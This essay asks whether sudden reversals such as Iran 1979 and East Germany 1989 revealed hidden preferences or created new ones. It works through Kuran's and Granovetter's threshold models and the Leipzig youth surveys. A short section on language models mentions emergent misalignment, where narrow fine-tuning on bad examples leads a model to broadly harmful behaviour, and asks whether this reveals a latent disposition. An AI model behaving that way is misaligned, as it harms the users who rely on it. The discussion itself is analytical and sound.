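# How to tell whether a sudden reversal revealed hidden preferences or created new ones

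## Two explanations of a sudden reversal

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran since 1941, left the country on 16 January 1979, after a year of demonstrations and strikes had crippled the economy. On 11 February power passed to Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had spent some fourteen years in exile. Millions of people who had lived quietly under the monarchy had turned against it within months. Populations sometimes reverse their behaviour this abruptly, and more recently language models have too. Observers then disagree about whether the reversal exposed existing preferences or created new ones.

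Hardly anyone expected the Shah to fall. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) recounts in *Sparks and prairie fires* that a CIA study in September 1977 found Iran to be an island of stability. Five months before the Shah's departure, the agency wrote that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Iran 1978-1979*). The Pentagon's intelligence agency expected him to stay in power for another ten years, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. In late October 1978 the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was still asking who the opposition groups were and what each represented, according to the CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978).

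The participants did little better. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. That December, by Kuran's account, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal opponent of the Shah, visited Khomeini near Paris in October 1978 to urge him to seek power gradually through parliamentary elections.

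The United States had some warning of the Iranian Revolution. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, points to detailed reports from the embassy in Tehran that may never have reached senior officials. The CIA's post-mortem, *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979), concedes an "obvious intelligence failure" but notes that by early November 1978 the agency's analysts had concluded that the Shah might fall. More importantly here, it reports that the analysts had no information on opinion, or on the intensity of feeling, outside the elite. Observers without that information would be equally surprised whether hidden opinion came out or opinion changed, so their surprise alone favours neither explanation.

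Kuran holds that much of the opposition existed before the reversal. People who dislike a government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a government can have wide public support even when its subjects privately hate it. Then a minor event leads a few of them to oppose it openly, their example emboldens others, and public support collapses. This is the revelation account, in which a reversal exposes preferences people already had.

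The sociologist Charles Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, thinks this misses what happened to many Iranians. He writes that "preferences changed," and that people who had not wanted to oust the Shah suddenly decided that they did. This is a version of the creation account, which holds that the reversal itself produces the preferences. In a crowd, this can happen through contagion, conformity or emotion, and in a language model it can happen through training.

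Kuran and Kurzman each leave room for the other's explanation. In Kuran's account, revolutionary leaders shape private preferences as well as expose them, and he credits Khomeini with persuading Iranians of almost all walks of life that an Islamic regime would serve them better. Kurzman says that the revolution was not *simply* a matter of hidden preferences coming out, which allows that some did. For most reversals, it makes sense to ask how much each account explains, and for which people.

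### Pressure, cascades and contagion

A private preference is what a person would choose or say without social pressure, and Kuran's test for it is the secret ballot. A public preference is what the person shows others. Kuran calls it preference falsification when perceived pressure makes someone show a public preference that differs from the private one. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, he gives the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Falsification requires acting out a preference one does not hold, so silence alone does not count. When the Shah founded a new official party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it. Kuran says many of them resented having to, but the accounts he relies on date from after the Shah's fall, when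 a record of secret dissent had become an advantage.

A cascade is a chain reaction in which each person's switch makes the next person's switch more likely. A person's threshold is the share or number of others who must switch before that person does. Kuran, who has built a formal model on this idea, says in his conversation with Mounk that the first person to criticise a regime does not know whether there will be a second, and the second does not know whether anybody is ready to be third. If there is no fourth, the regime arrests all three.

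A cascade can occur under either explanation, although Kuran made the idea famous as part of the revelation account. People who see others protest may gain the courage to act on views they already held, or they may adopt new ones. Endeavors reports that one Iranian told Kurzman he had gone to a demonstration only to see what was going on, and that when he saw so many people, "I suddenly decided to join in." His words fit a long-standing opponent of the Shah who at last felt safe, but they also fit a man who had no particular wish to overthrow anyone until he stood in that crowd.

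"Contagion" is similarly ambiguous. In ordinary use it means that a behaviour or feeling spreads from person to person through exposure, which sounds like the creation account. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. In *Toward a theory of behavioral contagion*, Wheeler starts with a person who wants to do something but also wants to avoid it, and argues that contagion requires the avoidance to weaken. On this definition, the person already had the wish, and seeing someone else act only released it. A claim that protest spread "by contagion" can therefore support either account, depending on which meaning the writer had in mind. Conformity, which means moving towards a group's position because the group holds it, requires no such prior wish.

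### Two possibilities outside the simple choice

People's opinions may have stayed the same while acting on them became less dangerous. In some countries everybody knows that everybody hates the government, but people stay at home because the army would shoot them if they protested. If the army stops shooting and they come out, the reversal has created no new preferences and revealed little that was hidden. Kuran himself thinks the Shah did much to start the Iranian Revolution by relaxing repression, loosening controls on the press and allowing open trials for civilians brought before military courts. Kurzman disputes this, because the Shah cracked down again in November 1977 and Iranians continued to fear the state throughout 1978. But the danger to each marcher also falls as a march grows, even if the state is as strong as before.

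Here the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. The CIA post-mortem criticises the agency's analysts for rarely asking how many Iranians would run a considerable risk of being shot. If few would, the army could end the protests with modest force, but if many would, it would have to kill so many people that its soldiers' morale might break. A person can want the Shah gone just as much in one year as in the next, yet march only in the second because marching has become less dangerous.

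The danger can also shift to people who don't show support for the revolution. According to Endeavors, some shopkeepers put Khomeini's photograph in their windows because they expected revolutionary youths to smash windows without one. Anyone who counted photographs to measure support for Khomeini would partly have been measuring fear of his followers. These shopkeepers' public preferences had changed, but their private ones may not have.

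The other possibility is that people had no settled preference until something forced them to choose. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that people often construct their preferences when they are asked to make a choice or judgment. He compares this to a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," while other umpires assume that each pitch is already a ball or a strike.

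The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. One typical bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. Its partner offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth the same on average:

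- Likely small win: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips
- Unlikely large win: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

Players first chose which bet they would rather play, and the choices split about evenly. Later they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the likely small win, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. This pattern can lose a player money. Suppose such a player values the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 10. An experimenter can sell him the long shot for 15, swap it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and buy that back for 10. The player has then lost 5 chips and holds neither bet, and the same trades can be repeated.

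Slovic attributes the pattern to how the question is asked. Asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while asking for a choice draws it to the chances of winning. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and tighter controls, but mostly failed. It did disappear in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The two bets had equal average value, so a slight change in emphasis could tip the balance. This does not imply that a committed monarchist would turn republican if a pollster reworded the question. Slovic limits his conclusion to judgments and choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and taking sides in a revolution is all three. Kurzman cites Slovic's work to support the point that people predict their own behaviour badly even in routine situations, and he argues that it would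 have been meaningless to ask Iranians beforehand what they would do if the whole country seemed to be rising up. Even a secret ballot is a less reliable test of what such people already prefer, because marking the paper may itself lead them to decide.

### When a preference counts as hidden

Suppose a bank clerk in Tehran marches against the Shah in December 1978. Her opposition was hidden until then only if she met three conditions.

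To count as a hidden preference, her opposition to the Shah must have existed earlier, say in 1977. It must also have been strong enough that she would have spoken or voted against him if the secret police had been gone and her employer indifferent. This second condition excludes passing moods and idle complaints. Most people have many contradictory ones, so almost any later conversion will match something the convert once complained about.

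The third condition is that an equally strong push the other way would not have given her the opposite preference. If a royalist crowd of the same size, with the same friends and colleagues in it, had filled her street, she might have waved the Shah's portrait out of prudence. That would be falsification and would not count against her having a hidden preference. The condition fails if she would have become a sincere royalist.

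People tend to skip this last condition, but without it the revelation account is true of everyone. Someone who becomes a revolutionary overnight did have something revolutionary in her already, in the sense that she had the capacity to become one. But that is also true on the creation account, since nothing can produce a preference in someone who is incapable of having it. A child who grows up speaking Persian in Isfahan had the capacity to learn Persian, but she would have learned Turkish in Istanbul, so it would be odd to say that Isfahan revealed the hidden Persian speaker in her.

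The pushes being compared have to be equally strong, because a violent enough push may turn almost anybody. Some cases are also intermediate. A clerk who had mildly disliked the Shah for years may meet the first two conditions and still have been open to persuasion by the royalists. If the crowd in her street then turned that dislike into a conviction, each explanation is partly true of her.

For any actual reversal, the conditions and the two further possibilities give five things to ask:

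1. What did these people want beforehand, and does any of the evidence for it date from that time?
2. What pressure held them back, and how did they behave where it was absent?
3. Would the same people have gone the other way under an equal push?
4. Did acting become safer, or standing aside more dangerous, while opinion stayed the same?
5. Did they have a settled preference at all, or does the answer depend on how someone asks?

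### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes for each input. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well, including the words of nurses, novelists and swindlers. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes change behaviour a great deal, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.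 The revelation account of such a change requires a latent disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way that exists before the event that makes it visible. A pretrained model's ability to write a convincing swindler does not establish that it has such a disposition, just as the child's ability to learn Persian did not make her a Persian speaker.

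## Working out what each explanation predicts

In 1989 Kuran turned the revelation account into a small mathematical model. It places every possible social order on a line from 0 to 1, with the government fixed at 0 and the opposition fixed at 1. Everybody else has a private preference, x, somewhere on the line. A person at 0.9, for example, wants almost everything the opposition wants. In a secret ballot between the two, people above 0.5 would vote for the opposition.

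Each person publicly sides with one of two camps, and two kinds of benefit affect the choice. Reputational utility is what a person gains by being a known supporter of a camp, such as companionship, a sense of importance, a job or safety from reprisals. It grows with the camp's share of public support. Integrity utility is the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, so it is greatest when a person's public stand matches x.

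Even someone who longs to see the Shah gone does not weigh the benefit of living under a different government when deciding whether to march, because one more marcher will hardly affect whether he goes. The economist Gordon Tullock had already built a theory of revolution on this point, but he left out integrity. In his theory, people join a revolution as soon as the personal rewards favour joining, even if they abhor its programme. Kuran objects that the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once, and that some held out at great peril even after he had fallen. If integrity is included, the keenest loyalists switch last because they find pretending hardest.

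### The point at which a person switches

Let S be the share of people whom a person expects to support the opposition, which leaves 1 − S for the government. Kuran allows many different formulas for the two utilities. In the simplest version, reputational utility equals the camp's share of support, and integrity utility equals the closeness of the camp to x. The two choices are then worth:

- Siding with the government: (1 − S) + (1 − x)
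- Siding with the opposition: S + x

The opposition is at least as attractive as the government when S + x ≥ (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S + x ≥ 1. A person with x = 0.7 who expects 20% of people to support the opposition values the government at 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and the opposition at 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so she stays quiet. If she expects 30%, she values both at 1.0 and joins the opposition, so her threshold is 1 − x, or 30%.

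By the same rule, a person with x = 0.2 joins at 80%, although he would still vote for the government in a secret ballot. So even Kuran's model does not imply that everyone in a revolutionary crowd had secretly opposed the government, since some of the last to join are frightened loyalists. Kuran uses this to explain why new regimes so often turn on their own supporters. Iran's new regime executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives marching against the Shah, and Kuran thinks its leaders had good reason to suspect that many marchers would desert them too.

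### Why a small shock can be enough

Suppose a fifth of the population has x = 0.9 and everyone else has x = 0.8. All of them strongly prefer the opposition, and their thresholds are 10% and 20% respectively. If they expect nobody to oppose the government openly, nobody does, and if they expect everybody to oppose it, everybody does. An equilibrium is a level of open opposition that comes about when people expect it, and this society has one at 0% and another at 100%.

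If a rumour spreads that 9% of people are about to come out against the government, nobody acts on it, because 9% is below everyone's threshold. If the rumoured figure is 10%, the fifth of people with the lowest thresholds come out. Open opposition is then 20%, which is enough for everyone else to join. A difference of one percentage point in the rumour can therefore determine whether everyone openly opposes the government or nobody does, without changing anyone's private preference.

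In one such society that Kuran draws, a revolution begins only if expected support for the opposition exceeds 50%, and it stops at 80%. In another, where the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, expected support only has to exceed 20%, and the revolution ends with everyone supporting the opposition. Kuran defines revolutionary potential as the size of the change that follows minus the jump in expected support needed to start it. It is 0.3 in the first society and 0.8 in the second, although open opposition starts at zero in both.

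His example of a small shock is Petrograd in February 1917. Many residents were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for something to do, and women were leaving the factories early to march for Women's Day. Together they formed a crowd big enough to attract more people, and the monarchy fell within four days.

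In Kuran's diagrams, growing discontent cannot set off a revolution by itself. In one of them, a fifth of the people want everything the opposition wants, but nobody speaks out because each would be alone. (Under the simplified rule above, a person with x = 1 marches even when S is zero.) Discontent makes a revolution easier to set off, but something else has to raise expectations or make joining more rewarding.

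Tipping can also occur when people take their own influence into account. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997) analyzes a group of ten in which any three can bring down the regime. Each person weighs the drawbacks of taking part against the chance that their participation will be decisive. Each takes part with a probability of zero, about 4% or about 28%, depending only on what they expect of one another.

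The weaker assumption is that a growing crowd always makes joining more attractive. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, the blogger Tom Slee (2012) points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one. He suggests that people may join large protests because large protests matter more. Kuran's equations can accommodate this, since his reputational utility includes a sense of importance. They are harder to reconcile with loyalists who become more committed as the opposition grows. Under S + x ≥ 1, a growing opposition can only win people over, but according to *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, theories of social identity imply that activists put more into their own movement when the other side's protest grows.

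### What thresholds leave out

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) assumes that each person will join a riot once a certain number of others have, and he doesn't ask where these thresholds come from. He imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. He then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in.

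Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." His warning also holds for a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. As he gradually widens the spread, the riot never exceeds about six people up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, but slightly above that, nearly all 100 join.

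Sometimes the more eager crowd is the one that does nothing. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which every member has a threshold of one. Each would act if one other person did, but nobody will go first, so nobody ever acts.

A person's threshold for joining in is also different from his preference. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or even much want to do it. They could not admit this without losing face, so they went along once the others had started. Kuran (1990) similarly argues in *Private and Public Preferences* that joining a riot shows that a person would rather riot than not, but not that he wants a new government.

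Granovetter leans towards the view that people already had the preferences they act on. He writes that his model suggests the members of a lynch mob arrived already disposed to join once enough others had, rather than having their values deranged by the mob. He allows that religious revivals may really convert people, but adds that a life of trouble and despair had predisposed many of the converts. His view doesn't follow from the model's arithmetic, which needs only a number for each person. The arithmetic works equally well whether that number is how many others must act before she dares to join them or how many must act before she is persuaded.

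### Ten colleagues

Ten people work in an office in a dictatorship, and a march passes the building every day. One of them joins on day 1 and one more joins each day after that, so all ten are marching by day 10. At least three different histories could explain this pattern.

In the first history, the opposition is hidden. All ten have wanted the government gone for years, but some have more to lose than others. One is about to retire and will march alone. Another has a son in the army and won't march until the other nine have. Kuran allows for such differences in *Now out of Never* (1991), noting that someone may have a high threshold because they are especially vulnerable to social pressure.

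Conversion produces the same marches. Here only one of the ten wants the government gone at first, and the other nine are content with it. One of the nine changes her mind after seeing a single colleague march. The next needs to see two, and the last needs to see nine. Each sincerely turns against the government and joins the march that same day.

Fear would also produce the march. Again, only one person wants change, but this time nobody else is persuaded. The other nine march because, once enough colleagues have left, staying at their desks would look like loyalty to the old regime.

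Suppose someone could hold a secret ballot in the office each evening:

| Evening of | Marchers in all three histories | Votes for change: hidden opposition | Votes for change: conversion | Votes for change: fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

All three explanations predict the same turnout every day, so even a detailed study of the marches could not tell them apart. A ballot held before the marches would give 10 votes for change if there is hidden opposition and 1 if people will be converted later. A ballot held afterwards would give 10 in both cases. The later ballot can show whether some people are only pretending to support change, but not how long the sincere supporters have held their view.

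The speed and size of a reversal therefore cannot show whether it revealed hidden preferences or created new ones, even under more elaborate theories. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2018) shows that two different sociological theories of revolution lead to the same S-shaped diagram, in which protest stays low while conditions slowly change and then jumps. Inferring from such a jump that people had been hiding their opinions assumes one explanation without ruling out the other.

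Slee objects to Kuran that, before an uprising, nobody can observe a difference between a nation of people who falsify their preferences and a nation of contented citizens, so the diagnosis always comes afterwards. The objection is fair when applied to public behaviour, but it goes too far when applied to the concept of preference falsification, because the two nations would vote differently in a secret ballot. Investigators can sometimes find substitutes for such a ballot, such as the surveys of young East Germans that an institute in Leipzig carried out.

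### Changing one's mind for a reason

A crowd can give people a good reason to think again, so the conversions in the office need not be mindless imitation. Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. The largest, on 6 November 1989, drew more than 300,000 people, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. She interprets the marches as an informational cascade, in which turnout revealed some of what the East German regime had hidden about its malign nature. As Slee describes her account, each citizen had had bad experiences with the government but did not know how badly it performed overall.

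A hypothetical nurse in Leipzig has waited eleven years for a flat. In September she blames bad luck and a lazy official, and in a secret ballot she would vote for the government. Then tens of thousands of people march on the ring road, and most of them look as ordinary as she does. She had expected a few hundred known dissidents, who would have taught her little because they would have marched against almost any government. She concludes from the crowd that many ordinary people have had experiences like hers. By November she blames the system, and in a secret ballot she would vote against the government.

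The nurse's opposition is new by the test of the secret ballot, so her case fits the creation account. But she still wants only what she always wanted, which is to be treated decently. Her beliefs about the government have changed in response to evidence. The marches revealed a hidden fact about the regime rather than an opinion she already held.

Lohmann adds that the demonstrations slowly died out as they stopped providing new information. This fits her account, since people learn little from another march once everyone knows the government is rotten. But it isn't strong support, because people also stop marching when they have won.

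People who learn from a crowd can reach the wrong conclusion. Economists use "information cascade" more narrowly than Lohmann does, to mean a situation in which it makes sense to ignore your own information and copy others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is right more often than wrong, and can see what earlier people did but not their hints.

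Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob follows his if it agrees with Ann's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both of them adopt, Carol should adopt too, even if her own hint is against it, because Ann's hint was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was. Nobody can learn anything from Carol's choice, since she would have made it either way. The next person is therefore in the same position and copies too, as does everyone after that. Thousands of people may agree because of just two hints. If each hint is right 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice in about 25% of cases, compared with 30% for Ann alone.

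Because Carol was close to indifferent, a little new information can end the cascade. If the nurse turned against the government only because others had, a credible report that the crowds had been much smaller than she had thought might lead her to support it again. The same report would not change the mind of someone who had hated the government for twenty years, although it might persuade him to stay at home.

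### When private preferences move in Kuran's theory

In the 1989 model, a person's private opinion, x, is "exogenous", which means that the model does not explain it. Kuran discusses several things that might change x, including an economic downturn, the arrival of television and a persuasive leader such as Khomeini, but x never responds to S. A person in the model may see a million people marching and join them without changing her private opinion.

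Kurzman objects to Kuran's assumption that preferences are fixed, and it does limit what the model can prove. Under that assumption, nobody in the model can be converted in the crowd. The model shows that hidden opposition is *enough* to produce a sudden revolution that nobody foresaw. That is an important result, but it isn't evidence that conversion didn't happen in Iran or anywhere else.

Kuran relaxed the assumption in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reviewing the book in The New Republic, describes two ways in which Kuran thinks pressure eventually changes private opinion. First, holding a belief that everyone around you finds stupid or offensive is distressing, and a person may give up the belief to relieve the distress. Second, if nobody dares to say a thing, children grow up without hearing it, and what was once unthinkable becomes "unthought."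 Kuran's main example is the Indian caste system. He argues that Hindu ideology led many untouchables to accept their deprivations as fair.

Prolonged pressure complicates the revelation account, because it hides opposition at first but may eventually eliminate it. Kuran likewise notes in *Now out of Never* that preference falsification distorts public debate, which in turn distorts how private preferences develop. So a long and effective dictatorship does not necessarily have much secret dissent, since its subjects may well have come to believe much of what they were pretending to believe.

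Private opinion can also change quickly. The New Republic quotes Kuran as writing that "a revolutionary bandwagon may help create the discontent that keeps it in motion." People who were essentially content may notice the government's failings when others desert it, and people who had resigned themselves may realise that change is possible. The contented ones are converts, much like the nurse in Leipzig. The resigned are harder to classify, since they may have wanted change all along and stopped thinking about it.

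Sunstein doubts that purely private preferences exist. He argues that a racist's private views may come from his family or town, and that the racist's public statements may be closer to what he thinks is right on reflection. This is a good reason not to treat private preferences as a person's true self, but it matters less for working out when people changed their minds. Everyone's opinions come from other people at some point, and the question here is only whether people formed them before the reversal or during it.

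### Predictions that differ

Besides a ballot held beforehand, three kinds of evidence could distinguish between the explanations. The first is the order in which people join. If the opposition was hidden, the people who already disliked the government most and had the least to lose should join first. If the crowd created the opposition, the people with the most contact with the marchers should join first, whatever they thought before.

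An argument that infers people's thresholds from the order in which they joined can easily become circular. Someone who marches on the second day must have had a low threshold, and if a low threshold counts as a sign of strong opposition, then every early marcher becomes a long-standing opponent by definition. Granovetter calls this inference "tautological" and describes an alternative, which David Dozier tried on records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, and then predicted what would happen in the other five. The predictions were good when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured during or after the period in question, which reintroduces the circularity.

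Contact with marchers is not conclusive either, because friends also make people braver. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will riot when half the crowd does, and who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. In a crowd of 100, 48 are rioting, which would be too few for him if he weighted everyone equally. But 15 of his 20 friends there have joined. Counting each friend twice, he gets 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. His friends brought him in without changing his disposition. The evidence would favour the creation of new preferences if contact predicted who joins and opinions recorded beforehand did not.

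A cleaner comparison would use people who weren't exposed to the crowd. Suppose some of the ten colleagues had been abroad, heard nothing of the marches, and then voted in a secret ballot. If they were hidden opponents, they would vote for change despite having done nothing in public. If it takes a crowd to convert them, they would vote for the government. If the crowd matters only as a source of information, an honest account of how the regime had behaved would change their minds, even if they never saw a march.

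Removing the crowd *after* the reversal is less useful, because an opinion that survives may be either an old one that people had hidden or a new one that lasted. People who had only been swept up might return to their earlier views once the streets emptied, and people who had been pretending would stop once it was safe.

The last comparison is a rerun with the same people and a slightly different starting point. Even if the opposition was hidden, the rerun might not produce the same revolution, so a different outcome would not show that the opposition was created. Granovetter illustrates this with a large city in which riot thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99% and crowds of 100 form at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start a riot. In another 14%, exactly one person is, but nobody has a threshold of 1%, so nobody joins. About half the crowds therefore produce no riot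 or a single rioter, while others may go much further, even though the city's dispositions have not changed.

Macy and Evtushenko found that some of this variation comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. When they let simulated people act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared. A stalled riot could restart when somebody joined by mistake. Real reruns might therefore agree more often than the crowds in Granovetter's model do, but whether turnout matched would not prove or disprove hidden opposition.

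The secret ballot at the end of each rerun is more informative than the turnout. Hidden opponents may march in one rerun and stay at home in the next, but they vote for change in both. People whose opinions depend on the crowd would vote for whichever side's crowd came out first. The table below has two columns for creation because people who learn from a crowd should behave differently from people who are carried along by it.

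| | Revelation: opposition was hidden | Creation through conformity or emotion | Creation through information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before the reversal | A secret ballot already shows wide opposition | A secret ballot shows little opposition | Little opposition, though many people have had bad experiences they put down to bad luck |
| Order of joining | The most opposed and those with least to lose go first | Those with most contact with the crowd go first, whatever their earlier opinions | Those with the worst experiences go first, and others follow when turnout surprises them |
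| Effect of removing the crowd | People stay quiet but remain opposed in private | Most never become opposed | People become opposed anyway if they learn the same facts another way |
| Result of a rerun | Turnout may vary, but the final secret ballot does not | The final secret ballot goes the way the first movers went | The final secret ballot usually follows the facts, but early mistakes can tip it the wrong way |

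## Finding evidence of private opinion from before the reversal

Evidence recorded before a reversal is better than anything people say afterwards, because nobody filling in a questionnaire in 1986 knew which opinions would be convenient in 1990. It also shows whether people held an opinion before the reversal began. The crowds of 1989 cannot have converted anyone who already opposed the regime in 1988.

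A secret ballot is the best evidence, and a whole country can take part in one. Confidential surveys come second. They can cover more subjects and repeat a question for years, but they work only if people believe the promise of confidentiality. Private papers such as diaries, letters and secret police reports come third, because they record what somebody thought or overheard on a particular day but rarely how many others agreed. On 6 November 1989, for example, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, reported to the party leader Egon Krenz that people generally thought the leadership was neither able nor honestly willing to reform. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, has published the report.

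What people recall after a reversal ranks last as evidence of what they privately thought before it. When researchers asked 387 East Germans in their mid-thirties whether East Germany had been a state without the rule of law, their answers varied markedly with their living circumstances at the time of the survey.

A ballot is the best evidence of private opinion only if voters trust its secrecy. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, doubt that people under a dictatorship ever do, since a vote against the regime could leave them at its mercy. East Germany's local elections of 7 May 1989 support this doubt. The authorities announced 98.85% approval, when the real share of votes against was probably between 10% and 20%. Even the corrected figure measures public rather than private preferences, because the voting was not secret. Ten months later, in a free election, the renamed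 ruling party won about one vote in six. Some of the voters who deserted it had been pretending in May and others had changed their minds since, but the two results don't show how many were in each group.

### Poland's ballot

Polish voters trusted the ballot, or at least voted as if they did. In June 1989 the communist government held a partly free election, which reserved most of the lower house for the party and its allies but allowed open competition for every seat in a new upper house. Solidarity, the trade union that had grown into a mass opposition movement in 1980, won 99 of the 100 upper-house seats. In *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, Hermansson (1992) calls Solidarity's victory a landslide.

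The vote came months before the mass demonstrations in Leipzig and Prague, so it is good evidence that opposition to communist rule in Poland did not depend on a revolutionary crowd. It is weaker evidence of how many Poles were opposed. Each seat went to the leading candidate, so a solid majority in every province was enough to win nearly all of them, and more than a third of the electorate stayed at home. The opposition was also hardly hidden, since millions of Poles had belonged to Solidarity before the government suppressed it. Hermansson quotes the historian Timothy Garton Ash, who called the changes in Poland and Hungary a "refolution", a mixture of reform from above and pressure from below that the two sides largely negotiated. East Germany is the harder case because its opposition had been much less visible.

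### The Leipzig surveys

East Germany had no free election until March 1990, and according to Holtmann and Köhler's *Wiedervereinigung vor dem Mauerfall* (2015), nobody inside the country ran representative surveys of the whole population. They think the leaders feared what such surveys would reveal and also found it easier not to know. Communist Czechoslovakia did measure public opinion, but the results went into an official bulletin that researchers had to keep to themselves. *Now out of Never* quotes a warning that the bulletin was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

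The exception in East Germany was the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig. From 1966 it ran more than 400 studies of pupils, apprentices, young workers and students, and the authorities kept its political findings secret until the autumn of 1989. Participants filled in anonymous questionnaires in groups. The samples were not representative, but the institute later matched those from different years for schooling and political activity to make them more comparable. The table gives the percentage who identified strongly with East Germany.

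| | Apprentices | Young workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 57 | 53 | 66 |
| 1979 | 40 | 38 | 51 |
| 1983 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| 1985 | 51 | 57 | 70 |
| 1986 | 48 | 46 | 68 |
| May 1988 | 28 | 32 | 52 |
| October 1988 | 18 | 19 | – |
| February 1989 | – | – | 34 |

Up to 1979 the question was about pride in being a citizen of "our socialist state", and from 1983 it was about feeling closely attached to the country. The softer wording may explain part of the recovery in the early 1980s. People could also feel attached to the country without approving of its government. The historian Dorothee Wierling attributes the mid-1970s peak more to economic strength and sporting success than to politics.

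Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with decades of steady hidden dissent. The share of apprentices who felt strongly attached to East Germany fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth by October 1988. That was a year before the mass demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not cause the decline. The share of apprentices who fully agreed that socialism would prevail throughout the world also fell, from half in 1984 to 10% in May 1988. Between 1986 and the spring of 1989, the share who identified barely or not at all with the ruling party rose from 21% to 53% among apprentices and from 7% to 36% among students. Even among party members, strong identification fell from 81% to 48%. The most likely cause is Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and the East German leadership's refusal to copy them.

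The revelation account therefore holds among the young, but over a much shorter period than people imply when they call the regime long despised. Much of the opposition that came into the open in 1989 was only two or three years old, and some was newer still. The institute asked tenth-graders in Leipzig whether the state exercised its power in the way they thought right. The share who said no rose from 25% in 1981 to 49% in 1988 and 85% at the end of October 1989, when the demonstrations were well under way. The protests may have changed some of these teenagers' minds, and others may have felt freer to answer honestly.

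### Were they afraid to answer?

Young people's answers in 1985 were too selective for lying to explain them fully, so the decline after 1986 can't have been only a decline in fear. In 1985, 51% of apprentices claimed a strong attachment to East Germany, but only 9% claimed one to the Soviet Union, and just 14% of male apprentices identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism, the official doctrine. Someone hiding his opinions from the authorities would have expressed strong support for all three.

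Attachment to the Soviet Union among students also rose from 19% in 1985 to 36% in 1986, after Gorbachev had come to power, but had fallen to 16% by May 1989. A gradual loss of fear would not produce this rise and fall, but hope followed by disappointment would.

Answers from 1990, when the regime could no longer punish anyone, also help test whether fear had shaped the earlier ones. Heublein et al. (1990), in *Studenten im Abseits der Vereinigung*, found that strong identification with East Germany among students was only 8% lower in 1990 than in the spring of 1989. They doubt that this was mere defiance of West Germany. If fear had produced the earlier answers, the figure should have fallen much further. But students were the most loyal of the groups, and the authorities had partly selected them for loyalty, so this is weaker evidence about apprentices and workers.

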